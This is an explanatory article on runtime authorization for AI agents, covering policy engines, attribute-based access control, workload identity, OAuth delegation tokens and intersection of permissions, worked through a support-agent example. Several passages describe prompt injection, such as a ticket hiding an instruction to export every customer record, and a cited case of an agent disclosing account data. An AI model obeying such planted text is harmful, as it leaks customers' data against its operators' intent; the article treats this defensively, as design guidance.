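# What a policy engine weighs before it permits an AI agent's action

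## What does a policy engine decide, and on what information?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to carry out a task. The tools let the agent look up a customer's record, edit a file, run a program or send an email. A tool call is a structured request to read, change or send something outside the model. A wrong call can leak or destroy data, so an organization can have calls checked before they run. The policy engine, called the policy decision point in standards documents, evaluates a proposed call against the organization's rules and returns a decision. A separate component, the enforcement point, intercepts the call, requests a decision from the policy engine and carries it out.

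A policy engine decides whether to permit one proposed action, in the simplest case with a yes or no. It does not plan the agent's task or assess the finished work. It can use only the facts supplied with the request and those it can look up. A fact that a rule can test is called an attribute. For an agent's action, the relevant attributes fall into seven groups: the agent making the request, the user it acts for, the resource, the action, the purpose, the earlier steps and the risk. *What Is AI Agent Runtime Authorization?*, Ernstberger's article for Kontext, a company that sells authorization checks, lists the same seven and adds the breadth of the credential.

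### How a model's output becomes a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot open a database by itself. The program that runs the model, its host, gives it a description of each available tool and the arguments that tool takes. When the model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, the host executes the request and returns the result, which may influence the model's next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence in a review of 89 sources. Its definition covers every model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, including both payments and lookups of a single record.

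The enforcement point belongs between the structured request and its execution. Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes", and the surrounding system must still establish who is asking, decide whether to permit the action, enforce the decision and keep a record. They do not accept a prompt instruction such as "ask before sending" as a substitute. A model may not follow such an instruction, and even when it does, there is no record of a policy decision.

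Suppose Mia, who works in customer support, hands a support agent ticket 812, in which the customer with account 456 asks whether an invoice is still open. The agent needs two tool calls. Call A reads that invoice, number 3107, in the billing system. Call B emails the answer to the address on file for account 456. The company's rules let the support agent read an invoice when the employee it works for has an open ticket from the account that owns the invoice. They also let it email that account about the ticket, at the address on file. Both rules require that nothing irregular has happened earlier in the run and that the risk signals are low. Under these rules, the policy engine permits both calls.

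Call A takes this route:

1. The model outputs a request to read invoice 3107.
2. The enforcement point holds the request. Nothing has reached the billing system yet.
3. The enforcement point collects facts that the model did not supply: the agent's identity from the authenticated connection, Mia's from her login, and the customer account from the ticketing system.
4. It sends these facts, together with the proposed action, to the policy engine.
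5. The policy engine finds the rules that apply, looks up any missing attribute it has access to, evaluates the rules and returns "permit".
6. The enforcement point releases the call. The billing system returns the invoice, and the host passes its contents to the model.

The model then drafts the email, and call B goes through the same steps with different values. A permit for call A does not apply to call B.

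Where the enforcement point sits affects what it can report. Surapani and colleagues compare six placements, from a guard next to the model to a check inside the service that owns the data, and find a recurring trade-off. A guard next to the model can access the ticket and Mia's request, but a call that reaches the billing system by another path bypasses it. A check inside the billing system is hard to bypass, but it often receives only the identity of the credential's holder and nothing about Mia or ticket 812. They therefore recommend several layers. Their comparison is based on how the architectures work, not on measured failure rates.

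### Why a valid credential does not settle the matter

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) makes this distinction. It is the standard reference on the subject, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-162. In the example, authentication shows that the caller is the company's support agent and that Mia has logged in, and both facts stay true whatever the agent attempts next.

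Ernstberger's article contains a case much like Mia's. An agent with valid credentials for a customer database reads one record to answer a question about an invoice. Later it comes across a hidden instruction to export all customer records and send them to an outside address. The credential may allow both operations, because it typically carries a scope (a category of access, such as reading customer records) and both operations are reads. The database service receives a valid credential each time, so it has no basis for treating the two requests differently.

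Ordinary software has the same weakness in principle, but it matters less there because a developer decides in advance which request follows which click, so whoever holds the credential can do roughly what the program allows. An agent's model chooses its calls while the task is running, partly based on text it has just read. Vendors have begun to sell products meant to address this problem. Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security* describes one from the security company Delinea that evaluates each action after the agent has connected. It gives the example of an agent that needs to retrieve information from a production database but should not delete records there. The article relies on Delinea's announcement, which explains the problem well enough but is not evidence that the product solves it.

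Short-lived, narrow credentials are a common recommendation, and they do limit misuse. A token valid only for reading invoice 3107 for the next few minutes would leave little to misuse. But some component still has to decide whether to issue that token for that invoice at that moment, and it needs the same facts about agent, user and task to do so, which means the authorization decision happens earlier but is just as hard.

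Prompt injection makes it especially important to distinguish a credential from its use. In a prompt injection, content that an agent reads contains hidden instructions, which the model may follow as if the user had given them. Ticket 812 is text from outside the company. If its last line demanded an export of every customer record, the model might make a tool call to do it, with the agent's real identity and Mia's real authority. Surapani and colleagues attribute the weakness to models giving everything in their input equal authority, whatever its origin. They class the attack as an authorization bypass whose severity depends on the authority the agent can reach, not on how sophisticated the hidden text is. On this view, a policy engine can stop the export without recognizing the injection, because no rule for answering a ticket covers exporting every record.

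### Roles, attributes and the origin of the architecture

Organizations have long based their access rules on roles. Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "support" and assigns people to it. This is easy to manage, and it works as long as everyone in a role should have the same access at all times. But Mia should be able to reach the invoices of account 456 only while she has a ticket from that account, and she may not have one tomorrow. To express this with roles alone, an administrator would need a new role for every ticket. Hu and colleagues call the general problem "role explosion", where administrators improvise many roles with few members each.

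Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids this by testing facts at the moment of the request. Hu and colleagues define it as deciding requests based on attributes of the subject (who asks), attributes of the object (what they want to reach), environment conditions such as the time or the current threat level, and policies that combine them. A role becomes one attribute among others. The rule for call A can stay fixed for years while its result changes between requests. For example, once Mia closes ticket 812, the policy engine refuses the same read under the same rule.

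The method's decisions can only be as reliable as the attributes they use. Surapani and colleagues point to a problem specific to agents. The software running an agent often cannot reliably supply some of the most useful attributes, such as the purpose of a call or whether untrusted text influenced it. The policy engine then either refuses too many actions or relies on values that come from the model whose actions it is supposed to control.

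The NIST guide to ABAC popularized the division of labor between policy engine and enforcement point, but the design is older. Its best-known technical form is XACML, an XML-based language for access rules first published in 2003, which also helped popularize it. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) traces the terms "policy decision point" and "policy enforcement point" to a 2001 internet terminology document and matches them to equivalents in a 1996 ISO framework.

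XACML also defines a policy administration point, where someone writes the rules, and a policy information point, which supplies attribute values missing from the original request. In the sequence that OASIS sets out, the policy engine can request further attributes before it decides. If the enforcement point in front of the billing system sent only an invoice number, the engine could obtain the owning account from the billing records, so neither the model nor the enforcement point would have to supply it.

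### The request format

XACML standardizes both the architecture and the rule language. The newer *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines only the messages between the two components and does not specify a rule language. This lets a company buy the components from different suppliers. The OpenID AuthZEN working group published the final specification in January 2026.

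A request has three required parts and one optional part. The subject is the user or machine about which the enforcement point is asking, the action is the type of access, and the resource is the target. The subject and the resource each need a type and an identifier, and the action needs a name. All three can carry additional properties. The optional context holds attributes of the environment, for which Gazitt and colleagues give examples such as the time of day and the location from which a request came. Call A could look like this:

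```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "support-agent",
    "properties": { "acting_for": "mia" }
  },
  "action": { "name": "read" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "invoice",
    "id": "3107",
    "properties": { "account": "456" }
  },
  "context": {
    "purpose": "answer_ticket",
    "ticket": { "id": "812", "account": "456", "status": "open" },
    "session": { "earlier_calls": 0, "refused_calls": 0 },
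    "risk": { "anomaly_score": 0.1 }
  }
}
```

The standard fixes the names of the four parts and the keys "type", "id", "name" and "properties". The company chooses everything else. The purpose here is a label that the support software attached when Mia handed over the ticket, so it is an interpretation of her request, not the model's account of its own plan. The anomaly score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unusual the call is.

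The enforcement point sends the request over an encrypted web connection, and the policy engine replies with a decision of true or false. The reply may also include details, such as a reason or a demand for stronger authentication. A refusal has "false" in the body of the reply but still carries 200, the web status code for success, because the engine processed the request without trouble. Error codes are reserved for faults such as a missing required part. An enforcement point programmed to treat code 200 as permission would therefore let every refused call through.

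Some of the seven inputs fit the four parts better than others. The table shows each input's value for both permitted calls and one workable placement for that input.

| Input | Call A | Call B | Place in the request | Field of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Support agent | Support agent | Subject | Yes, if the agent is the subject |
| Delegated user | Mia | Mia | Property of the subject | No |
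| Resource | Invoice 3107, account 456 | Address on file, account 456 | Resource | Yes |
| Action | Read | Send email | Action | Yes |
| Intent, as interpreted from Mia's request | Answer ticket 812 | Answer ticket 812 | Context | No |
| Session state | No earlier calls | Invoice 3107 read | Context | No |
| Risk signals | Anomaly score 0.1 | Anomaly score 0.1 | Context | No |

The delegated user, the person on whose behalf and with whose authority the agent acts, is hard to represent because a request has one subject and an agent's call involves two parties. A company can name the agent as subject and record Mia as a property, as above, or do the reverse. Either choice works inside one company, but a policy engine whose rules expect Mia as the subject will misread requests that name the agent instead. XACML had already allowed several subjects in one request, with a separate category for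 each capacity in which someone acts, for cases such as a large payment that two people must approve.

Intent, session state and risk signals have no dedicated fields, but they can all be sent in the context. However, they have no shared meaning there. One supplier may write "purpose" where another writes "task", and a rule that tests one key will find nothing under the other. Adding a fifth part named "intent" to the standard four would not help, because Gazitt and colleagues require a recipient to ignore fields it does not recognize. A policy engine unfamiliar with the addition would decide as if it were absent, without raising an error.

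The format also does not establish that any value is true. Encryption protects the message in transit, and the policy engine should authenticate the enforcement point that sent it. Gazitt and colleagues state that the engine has to trust the enforcement point's values, because the enforcement point is responsible for carrying out the decision anyway. Checking the values from a dishonest enforcement point would indeed gain little, since it could ignore a refusal. But the argument does not cover an honest enforcement point that takes its values from an unreliable source. If the support software had copied "answer_ticket" from the model's output instead of from Mia's handover, the request would look the same, and the policy engine would reach the same decision.

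## Which agent is asking?

In the request for call A, the subject's identifier is "support-agent". That name can refer to four different things, any of which can change while the name and the other three stay the same.

| What the name may refer to | In the example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The support agent as a product that the company runs | The company replaces it with another product |
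| Running instance | The process working on ticket 812 for Mia | Any restart |
| Model version | The language model that chooses the steps | The company or the model's supplier switches to another version |
| Configuration | The prompts, and the tools the model can call | A developer edits a prompt or adds a tool |

The rule determines which of the four matters. If one process behaves strangely, the company wants to stop that instance without stopping the ones working for Mia's colleagues. If a model version turns out to be easy to mislead, the company may want to block every application that uses it. A rule that lets "the support agent" read invoices depends on someone having examined a particular configuration, which may no longer be in use.

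Telling an agent from a person can be difficult. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, studies coding agents that run on engineers' laptops and act on the engineers' behalf in Amazon's cloud, AWS. These agents leave session identifiers in environment variables, which are settings that a program passes on to the programs it starts. An administrator can use these identifiers to trace an event to an agent and to one of its sessions. This works because, as Steele observes, agents generally do not try to hide. But any program on the laptop can set or delete such a variable, so the variables alone do not prove to a remote identity service which agent, if any, is acting.

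### How a program obtains an identity under SPIFFE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving identities to workloads. In SPIFFE, a workload is a piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, possibly in many running instances. Each workload has a SPIFFE ID, and the support agent's might be `spiffe://company.example/support/agent`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, meaning the organization or department whose authority signs the identities, and `/support/agent` names the workload. The workload proves its identity with a signed document that contains this ID. The document is either a token or an X.509 certificate, the type that secure websites use.

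A simpler method would be to store a password or key alongside the program, but anyone who copied the key could then pose as the agent. Under SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, the specification itself, a workload presents no secret when it asks for its identity. The software around it can examine the process instead. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the sequence for SPIRE, a widely applicable implementation of the standard. If the support agent ran on a rented AWS machine, the sequence would be:

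1. An administrator registers the support agent with the SPIRE server, which signs identities. The entry pairs the SPIFFE ID with properties that the process must have, such as the operating-system user it runs as.
2. A SPIRE helper program starts on the machine, obtains an identity document for that machine from AWS and sends it to the server. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)
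3. The server asks AWS to confirm the document. This step is node attestation.
4. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and sends it the registration entries that apply to the machine. It also signs certificates for the workloads in those entries, and the helper stores them.
5. The support agent's process asks the helper for an identity over a local connection.
6. The helper finds out from the operating system's kernel which process is calling, and looks up its properties. This step is workload attestation.
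7. The helper compares these properties with the registration entries and returns the matching certificate, along with the private key that belongs to it.

The support agent can now use the certificate to open an encrypted connection to the enforcement point. The enforcement point checks the certificate's signature against the trust domain's public keys, and the caller must prove that it holds the private key. The enforcement point then takes the subject of the request from the certificate rather than from the model, so text in a ticket cannot change it. SPIFFE recommends certificates over tokens wherever possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token in transit can reuse it to impersonate the workload. The keys are short-lived, which limits the damage if one leaks.

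The result relies on AWS to attest to the machine, the kernel to report the properties of the process, and the administrator to confirm that these properties belong to the support agent. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts both projects, describes the verification as covering the infrastructure and how the workload came to run on it.

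The identity can be no more specific than the registered properties. If the entry lists only an operating-system user, every program running as that user can obtain the support agent's certificate. A stricter entry can also require a hash of the program file (a kind of fingerprint), which Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, includes among the properties that attestation can check. But a program often loads its prompts from a database and calls its model over the network, in which case the hash doesn't cover the prompts or the model.

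SPIFFE also depends on workloads being isolated well enough that a malicious one cannot steal another's credentials, but it does not specify how to isolate them. Because several instances of a workload may share a SPIFFE ID, the ID alone may not distinguish the process working for Mia from one working for a colleague.

### The registration record and the configuration hash

To find out whether an agent still has the prompts and tools that the company approved, the policy engine needs a record of what those were. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a registration record for every agent, containing its owner, registered purpose, risk class, tool configuration and a hash of its definition. The support agent's record could look like this, with the hash shortened:

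```json
{
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "owner": "head of customer support",
  "registered_purpose": "answer customer tickets",
  "risk_class": "medium",
  "tools": ["read_invoice", "send_email"],
  "definition_hash": "9f2c...41ab"
}
```

An agent whose record lacks an owner, purpose or risk class fails a check at deployment. The risk class lets the company set stricter rules for some agents, such as fixed operating hours or human approval before a high-risk agent sends anything outside the company. The registered purpose is the same in every run, so the policy engine can tell from it that the support agent exists to answer tickets, but not whether call A helps answer the current ticket.

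A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same value, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same value. Kaptein and colleagues have the policy engine recompute the hash of the running definition at the start of each task and compare it with the registered one. In their framework, a policy returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that an action would violate it. For agent *A*, the integrity policy returns only the two extremes:

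- 0 if the hash of the running definition equals the registered hash *h(A)*
- 1 if the two differ

Since this check depends only on the agent, the policy engine can run it before the agent takes its first step and reject the agent if it has changed. When a developer revises a prompt or adds a tool, the company registers the agent again. The new hash replaces the old one, so last year's build would also fail the check if somebody redeployed it.

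The design has several gaps that a company would have to close itself:

- A hash reveals that something changed, but not whether the change matters. A corrected spelling mistake in a prompt causes the same mismatch as a new tool for deleting records.
- Kaptein and colleagues mention prompts and tools as parts of the definition, but not the model version. If the definition refers to a supplier's "latest" model, the supplier can replace the model without affecting the hash. The company can name an exact version instead, but if the model runs on the supplier's servers, the hash covers only that name.
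- The policy engine has to read the definition that is actually running. If the agent's own software reported the hash, a modified build could simply send the registered value.
- Some agents can run code and may rewrite their prompts or create new tools in the middle of a task. A check at the start of a task would miss this until the next task begins.

Kaptein and colleagues present their framework as a conceptual contribution, without experiments. They give no figures for how many harmful changes the check catches or how often it stops an agent over a harmless one. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine that performs this check at the start of a task.

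### Call A from a changed build and from a shared account

Suppose a developer gives the support agent a tool for exporting customer records, as a test, and deploys this build without registering it. Mia then hands over ticket 812, and call A is otherwise unchanged. The policy engine now returns "deny" because the running definition does not match the registered hash. If the company checks only at the start of a task, as Kaptein and colleagues propose, the refusal comes before the model can request the invoice. If it repeats the check for every call, the enforcement point stops call A.

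The company granted the permission to a two-tool agent that someone had examined. Nobody has examined the new build, which adds an export tool, so the engine denies the call even though reading invoice 3107 would have done no harm and doesn't involve that tool. The engine will permit the same call once the developer removes the export tool or the company approves and registers the new build.

The second change restores the registered build but connects it through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The company's sales agent and reporting agent use the same account, "crm-automation", so the policy engine receives that name as the subject of call A. It again returns "deny", this time because the rule permits the support agent to read the invoice, and the call could have come from any of the three agents. The hash check also fails because the engine cannot determine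 which registration record to use.

The support agent's software could add its own name to the request, but the sales agent's software could add that name too. The company could instead permit "crm-automation" to read invoices, which would make call A work but would let the sales and reporting agents read them too. If one of the three agents later caused trouble, the company would find only the shared name in its logs, and disabling the account would stop all three.

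### How the large cloud providers represent agents

The three largest cloud providers now let a company avoid this by making each agent a principal, an entity that an administrator can grant permissions to directly. The providers differ in what they attach the agent's identity to.

Google Cloud gives each agent a SPIFFE ID derived from the cloud resource that hosts it. The agent's certificate is valid for 24 hours and Google renews it automatically. Access tokens for Google's own services are cryptographically bound to the certificate, so a thief cannot use a stolen token elsewhere. By default, workloads do not share these identities, and developers cannot create long-lived keys for them, as they can for service accounts. If a company deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement still gets a new identity, and an administrator has to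 grant its permissions again. The old grants stay in the policies, inactive, until someone removes them. The hash check would treat the two agents as the same, since their definitions are identical.

Microsoft's directory service, Entra, creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. Microsoft advises against giving agents ordinary user accounts, because security rules written for human sign-ins do not apply to them correctly. It also advises against using its older application identities, which do not require a sponsor (a person on the business side who answers for the agent). It recommends a separate identity for each agent instance, so that an administrator can disable one without affecting the rest.

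Although these identities have separate names in a log, they have no credentials of their own. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent created from it. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint prevents all of its agents from authenticating, which is useful in an emergency. But Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint gains access to all its agent identities, including those in other organizations' directories.

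AWS's AgentCore service automatically creates a workload identity when a company deploys an agent on it. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes this identity as persisting across deployment environments, and administrators can refer to it in access policies. In December 2026, AWS also began a preview for agents that share a role, which is AWS's equivalent of the "crm-automation" problem. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that AWS assigns each workload an identity based on attestation from the service that runs it, and that companies can use this identity in access policies and logs. The credentials follow the SPIFFE specification. Tokens last at most one hour, and certificates last 12 hours by default, though administrators can shorten that to one hour, according to 林 (2026) in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent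 擁有獨立身分憑證*, a Chinese-language news report. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* reports that AWS also plans to give verifiable identities to sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of its task.

Google derives an agent's identity from the resource that hosts it, and Microsoft's agent identity is an entry in a directory. Neither is computed from the agent's prompts or model, so a company that wants to detect changes to an agent's configuration still needs something like the hash check.

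### A misled agent still has a valid identity

An agent compromised by prompt injection can still pass all of these checks. Kaptein and colleagues use a case close to Mia's, in which a customer service agent retrieves a support ticket with hidden instructions, follows them and discloses account data. If ticket 812 contained such instructions, the support agent would still run on the same machine, as the same process, with a valid certificate. Its hash would also match, because the ticket is data the model reads during the task, not part of the registered definition. Binding a token to a certificate would not help either, because that protects against a thief who uses the token elsewhere, and here the rightful holder makes the call.

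Identity limits what a misled agent can achieve, because the policy engine can apply the support agent's rules instead of the wider permissions of a shared account. But call A and a request for another customer's invoice come from the same agent, so the engine needs other inputs to tell them apart. Surapani and colleagues therefore do not automatically trust the decisions of the agent that plans a task, even when its identity is certain.

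The same limit applies to agents from outside a company. Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a website verify an agent's provider from cryptographically signed requests. Biometric Update notes that the protocol does not establish whether the agent's user authorized a particular action.

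## Whose authority is the agent using?

Call A can get permission to read invoice 3107 from Mia's access or from the support agent's own account in the billing system. Mia is allowed to read the invoice because she has an open ticket from account 456. The agent's account can read every customer's invoices so that the agent can work for any employee. The agent has the same certificate whichever permission it uses.

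An agent acting as itself presents only its own credential, which identifies it to the billing system as "support-agent". Under delegation, the agent presents its own identity together with Mia's, which shows the billing system that it is acting for her. Under impersonation, the agent presents a credential that identifies Mia alone. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes an impersonator as indistinguishable from the user within the rights that the credential covers. A server can limit impersonation to certain rights, a short period or a single use, but the billing system's log would still show that Mia read an invoice, even if only the agent opened it.

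### The confused deputy

Programs that hold authority from two sources caused trouble long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

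Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It was supposed to write statistics with its own permission and debugging output with the user's, but it could not indicate which permission applied to a given write. Checking file names would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file.

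The staff first added a command that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions did not concern files. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

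The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. An employee who isn't allowed to see account 456 can ask the agent for invoice 3107, and the agent can fetch it using its own account. This can happen without prompt injection or a mistake by the model. Delegation resembles the staff's first repair because the call still refers to an invoice by number, and a separate component has to check whether the user may read it.

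### How a token records the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets a program reach someone's data in another service without their password. An authorization server issues the program an access token instead. Token exchange extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service. For call A, the exchange could run as follows:

1. Mia logs in, and the support software receives a token that represents her.
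2. The software that runs the agent sends this token to the authorization server as the "subject token". It adds an "actor token" that represents the agent, names the billing system as the target and requests the scope `invoices.read`.
3. The server validates both tokens. Mia's token may include a `may_act` entry that names the agent as a party allowed to act for her, and the server can check that too.
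4. If its policy allows the exchange, the server returns a new token for the billing system.

Decoded, the new token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://billing.company.example",
  "exp": 1791369000,
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "sub": "mia@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/support/agent" }
}
```

The first three entries are the issuer, the intended service and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The user is in "sub", and the agent, here listed by its workload identity, is in "act". Servers typically sign such tokens, so replacing Mia's name with another would invalidate the signature.

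The authorization request for call A names the agent as subject instead, so the enforcement point has to translate between the two formats.

Without an actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, with Mia in "sub" and no "act". Even with an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the agent. A token without "act" therefore doesn't prove that a person made the call.

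The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels Mia's login token a minute later, the billing token may remain valid until it expires. This matters less if the policy engine looks up Mia's current permissions at every call.

### Chains of agents

Suppose the support agent asks a billing agent to read invoices. RFC 8693 records this by making the billing agent the outer "act" and nesting the support agent inside it. However, the RFC allows only the token's top-level entries and the current actor to influence an access decision, and keeps earlier actors for information. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft on using these entries consistently, adds that nesting is not independent proof of the earlier steps. The billing system therefore has to trust that the server that issued the latest token checked and copied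 the history correctly.

Inside one organization, a request often passes through many services. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token for each transaction. The token is valid for minutes or less and carries the user's identity and the details of the original request to every service along the way. The Internet Engineering Task Force's OAuth working group backs the draft and plans to submit it for approval in December 2026.

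Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends this design in an individual draft, last revised in October 2026. An agent that passes work on should first request a replacement token. The token service then updates a block called `agentic_ctx`, which describes the chain. If the support agent involved the billing agent, the main entries would change like this:

| Entry | Support agent's token | Billing agent's token | Rule for replacement |
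|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Mia | Mia | Never changes |
| `act` | Support agent | Support agent | Never changes |
| `scope` | `invoices.read` | `invoices.read` | May only become narrower |
| `originator` (in `agentic_ctx`) | Support agent | Support agent | Never changes |
| `proximate_agent` (in `agentic_ctx`) | Support agent | Billing agent | Names the latest agent |
| `hop_count` (in `agentic_ctx`) | 1 | 2 | Rises by one per agent |

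A company can also rate how far it trusts each agent and have the token carry the lowest rating in the chain. An outside agent with a low rating then gains nothing by sending its request through a trusted internal one. The token service rejects chains above a maximum length, which stops agents that keep calling each other in a loop. If an agent forwards its old token instead of requesting a replacement, the service undercounts the chain's length.

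These documents define "act" differently. In RFC 8693 and in McGuinness's draft, the outer "act" names the agent making the current call. In Raut's draft, it stays fixed on the agent that first received the user's authority. If a rule written for the first meaning were used on a token that follows Raut's draft, it would apply the support agent's permissions to a call from the billing agent. Both drafts are individual proposals and may still change, so for now a company has to choose a meaning itself.

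Raut also requires the software around the model to handle the token exchange. The model must not be able to call the exchange as a tool, and no token may appear in the text it reads or writes. An instruction hidden in ticket 812 could still mislead the model into requesting the wrong invoice, but the model could not obtain a token of its own choosing.

### The intersection rule

With both identities in the request, the policy engine can apply three limits. Let *U* be the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may take, and *S* the set that the token's scope covers. The agent's effective authority *E* is their intersection, the actions that all three sets contain:

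*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*

The user's limit applies because delegation, as McGuinness defines it, means authorizing another party to exercise a subset of one's own rights, so Mia cannot pass on a permission she lacks. The agent needs a separate limit because, as Surapani and colleagues note, a user may request something that the company's policy prohibits. Conversely, a company may give an agent tools that a particular user is not allowed to use. The scope then restricts what this one token permits, even where Mia and the agent are both allowed to do more.

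For call A, suppose the company has three customers, with accounts 456, 789 and 901. Mia has open tickets from the first two and may read their invoices, email them and issue them credits. The agent's own permissions cover invoices and email for all three customers, but not credits. The token has the scope `invoices.read`.

- *U* = {read 456, read 789, email 456, email 789, credit 456, credit 789}
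- *A* = {read 456, read 789, read 901, email 456, email 789, email 901}
- *S* = {read 456, read 789, read 901}
- *E* = {read 456, read 789}

The policy engine permits call A, "read 456", because it is in *E* and the rule's other conditions hold. *E* excludes credits because the agent may not issue them, and account 901 because Mia may not see it. It excludes email only because of the token's scope, so the agent needs another token for call B.

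*E* still contains "read 789", which has nothing to do with ticket 812. The intersection is an upper limit, and restrictions derived from Mia's request can narrow it further.

A scope is an upper limit too. `invoices.read` covers account 901 but doesn't give Mia access to that account. Scopes can also cover more than anyone intended, because requesting several scopes for several services means requesting every scope at every service. A token with the scopes `read` and `send` for both the billing and the mail system would let the agent read mail, which neither call A nor call B requires. Using a separate token for each system avoids this.

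Each further delegation adds two more limits. If the first agent's effective authority is *E*₁, and the second agent has permissions *A*₂ and a token with scope *S*₂, then:

*E*₂ = *E*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *S*₂

*E*₂ can never contain an action missing from *E*₁. Suppose the billing agent may read invoices and issue credits for all three customers. Mia also has permission to issue credits, but the support agent between them does not, so the billing agent cannot issue one in this run.

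The billing system could easily miss this if it considered only Mia and the current agent, because "credit 456" is in both of their sets. Under RFC 8693, it must ignore earlier agents, so the token's scope has to preserve the support agent's limit. Under Raut's rule, a token that starts with `invoices.read` can never gain a scope for credits. But if the company used one broad scope, `billing`, for both reading and crediting, the support agent's limit would be lost when that agent handed over the task.

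### Call A for Ben, and with no user present

Now Ben, a colleague who may not see account 456, gives the support agent ticket 812. Call A is otherwise unchanged. Ben's permissions are {read 789, email 789, credit 789}, so *E* shrinks to {read 789} and the policy engine returns "deny". The agent's service account could still read the invoice, but *E* includes only permissions that are in all three sets, not just in *A*.

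The policy engine can reach this result only if it knows about Ben. The table compares the three ways of making the call, assuming that the decision relies entirely on the identities in the credential:

| How the agent calls | Identity in the credential | Limits that apply | Call A for Mia | Call A for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As itself | Agent | *A* and *S* | Permit | Permit |
| On behalf of the user | User and agent | *U*, *A* and *S* | Permit | Deny |
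| Impersonating the user | User | *U* and *S* | Permit | Deny |

When the agent makes calls under its own identity, Ben gets an invoice he isn't allowed to see, just as the user in Hardy's example got the compiler to write to a protected file. Having the agent impersonate the user prevents this, but then the agent is no longer limited by its own permissions. If the token's scope covered credits, the agent could issue a credit in Mia's name, even though the company never gave the agent permission to do so.

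In the last variation, the company starts the agent at 2 a.m. to work through open tickets, when no employee is logged in. If the policy engine skips the missing user, *E* becomes *A* ∩ *S* and the agent can read the invoices of all three customers, which is more than it could read when acting for Mia. If the engine treats a missing user as one with no permissions, *E* is empty. The company's rule for call A requires an employee with an open ticket, so the correct decision is "deny".

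A company that wants an agent to run on a schedule has to decide whose authority the agent uses. In Raut's draft, such an agent typically gets a token with itself in "sub" and no "act". The company can write a separate rule for these tokens, perhaps one that lets the agent read invoices and draft replies but leaves an employee to send the replies in the morning.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allow for a scheduled program that impersonates a user, whom it chooses based on information it can access. It might choose Mia because ticket 812 is assigned to her, and the policy engine would then permit call A. But Mia asked for nothing that night, and anyone who can reassign tickets could change whose authority the program uses. A better-documented alternative is for Mia to agree in advance. The authorization server can then issue a refresh token, which the program can use to get access while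 she is away.

### Tying each call to a signed message

A correct token for Mia does not show that the current request came from her. In a shared chat channel, Ben might write after Mia and claim that she has approved his request. If the agent's software accepted his claim and used Mia's token, the policy engine would check Mia's permissions instead of Ben's. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a gateway that identifies the user from signed messages and never relies on the agent's claim about who is present.

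Each user has a secret key that the gateway also holds. For every message, the user's software computes an HMAC, a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The code covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number for one-time use. The gateway then proceeds as follows:

1. It rejects the message if the time is outside a set window (300 seconds by default), the code is wrong, or the random number has already appeared.
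2. It ties the session to the sender of the first valid message and rejects messages from other users in that session.
3. It marks the latest valid message as active for a limited time.
4. It requires the agent to send the active message's identifier with every tool call, looks up who signed that message, and applies that person's permissions.

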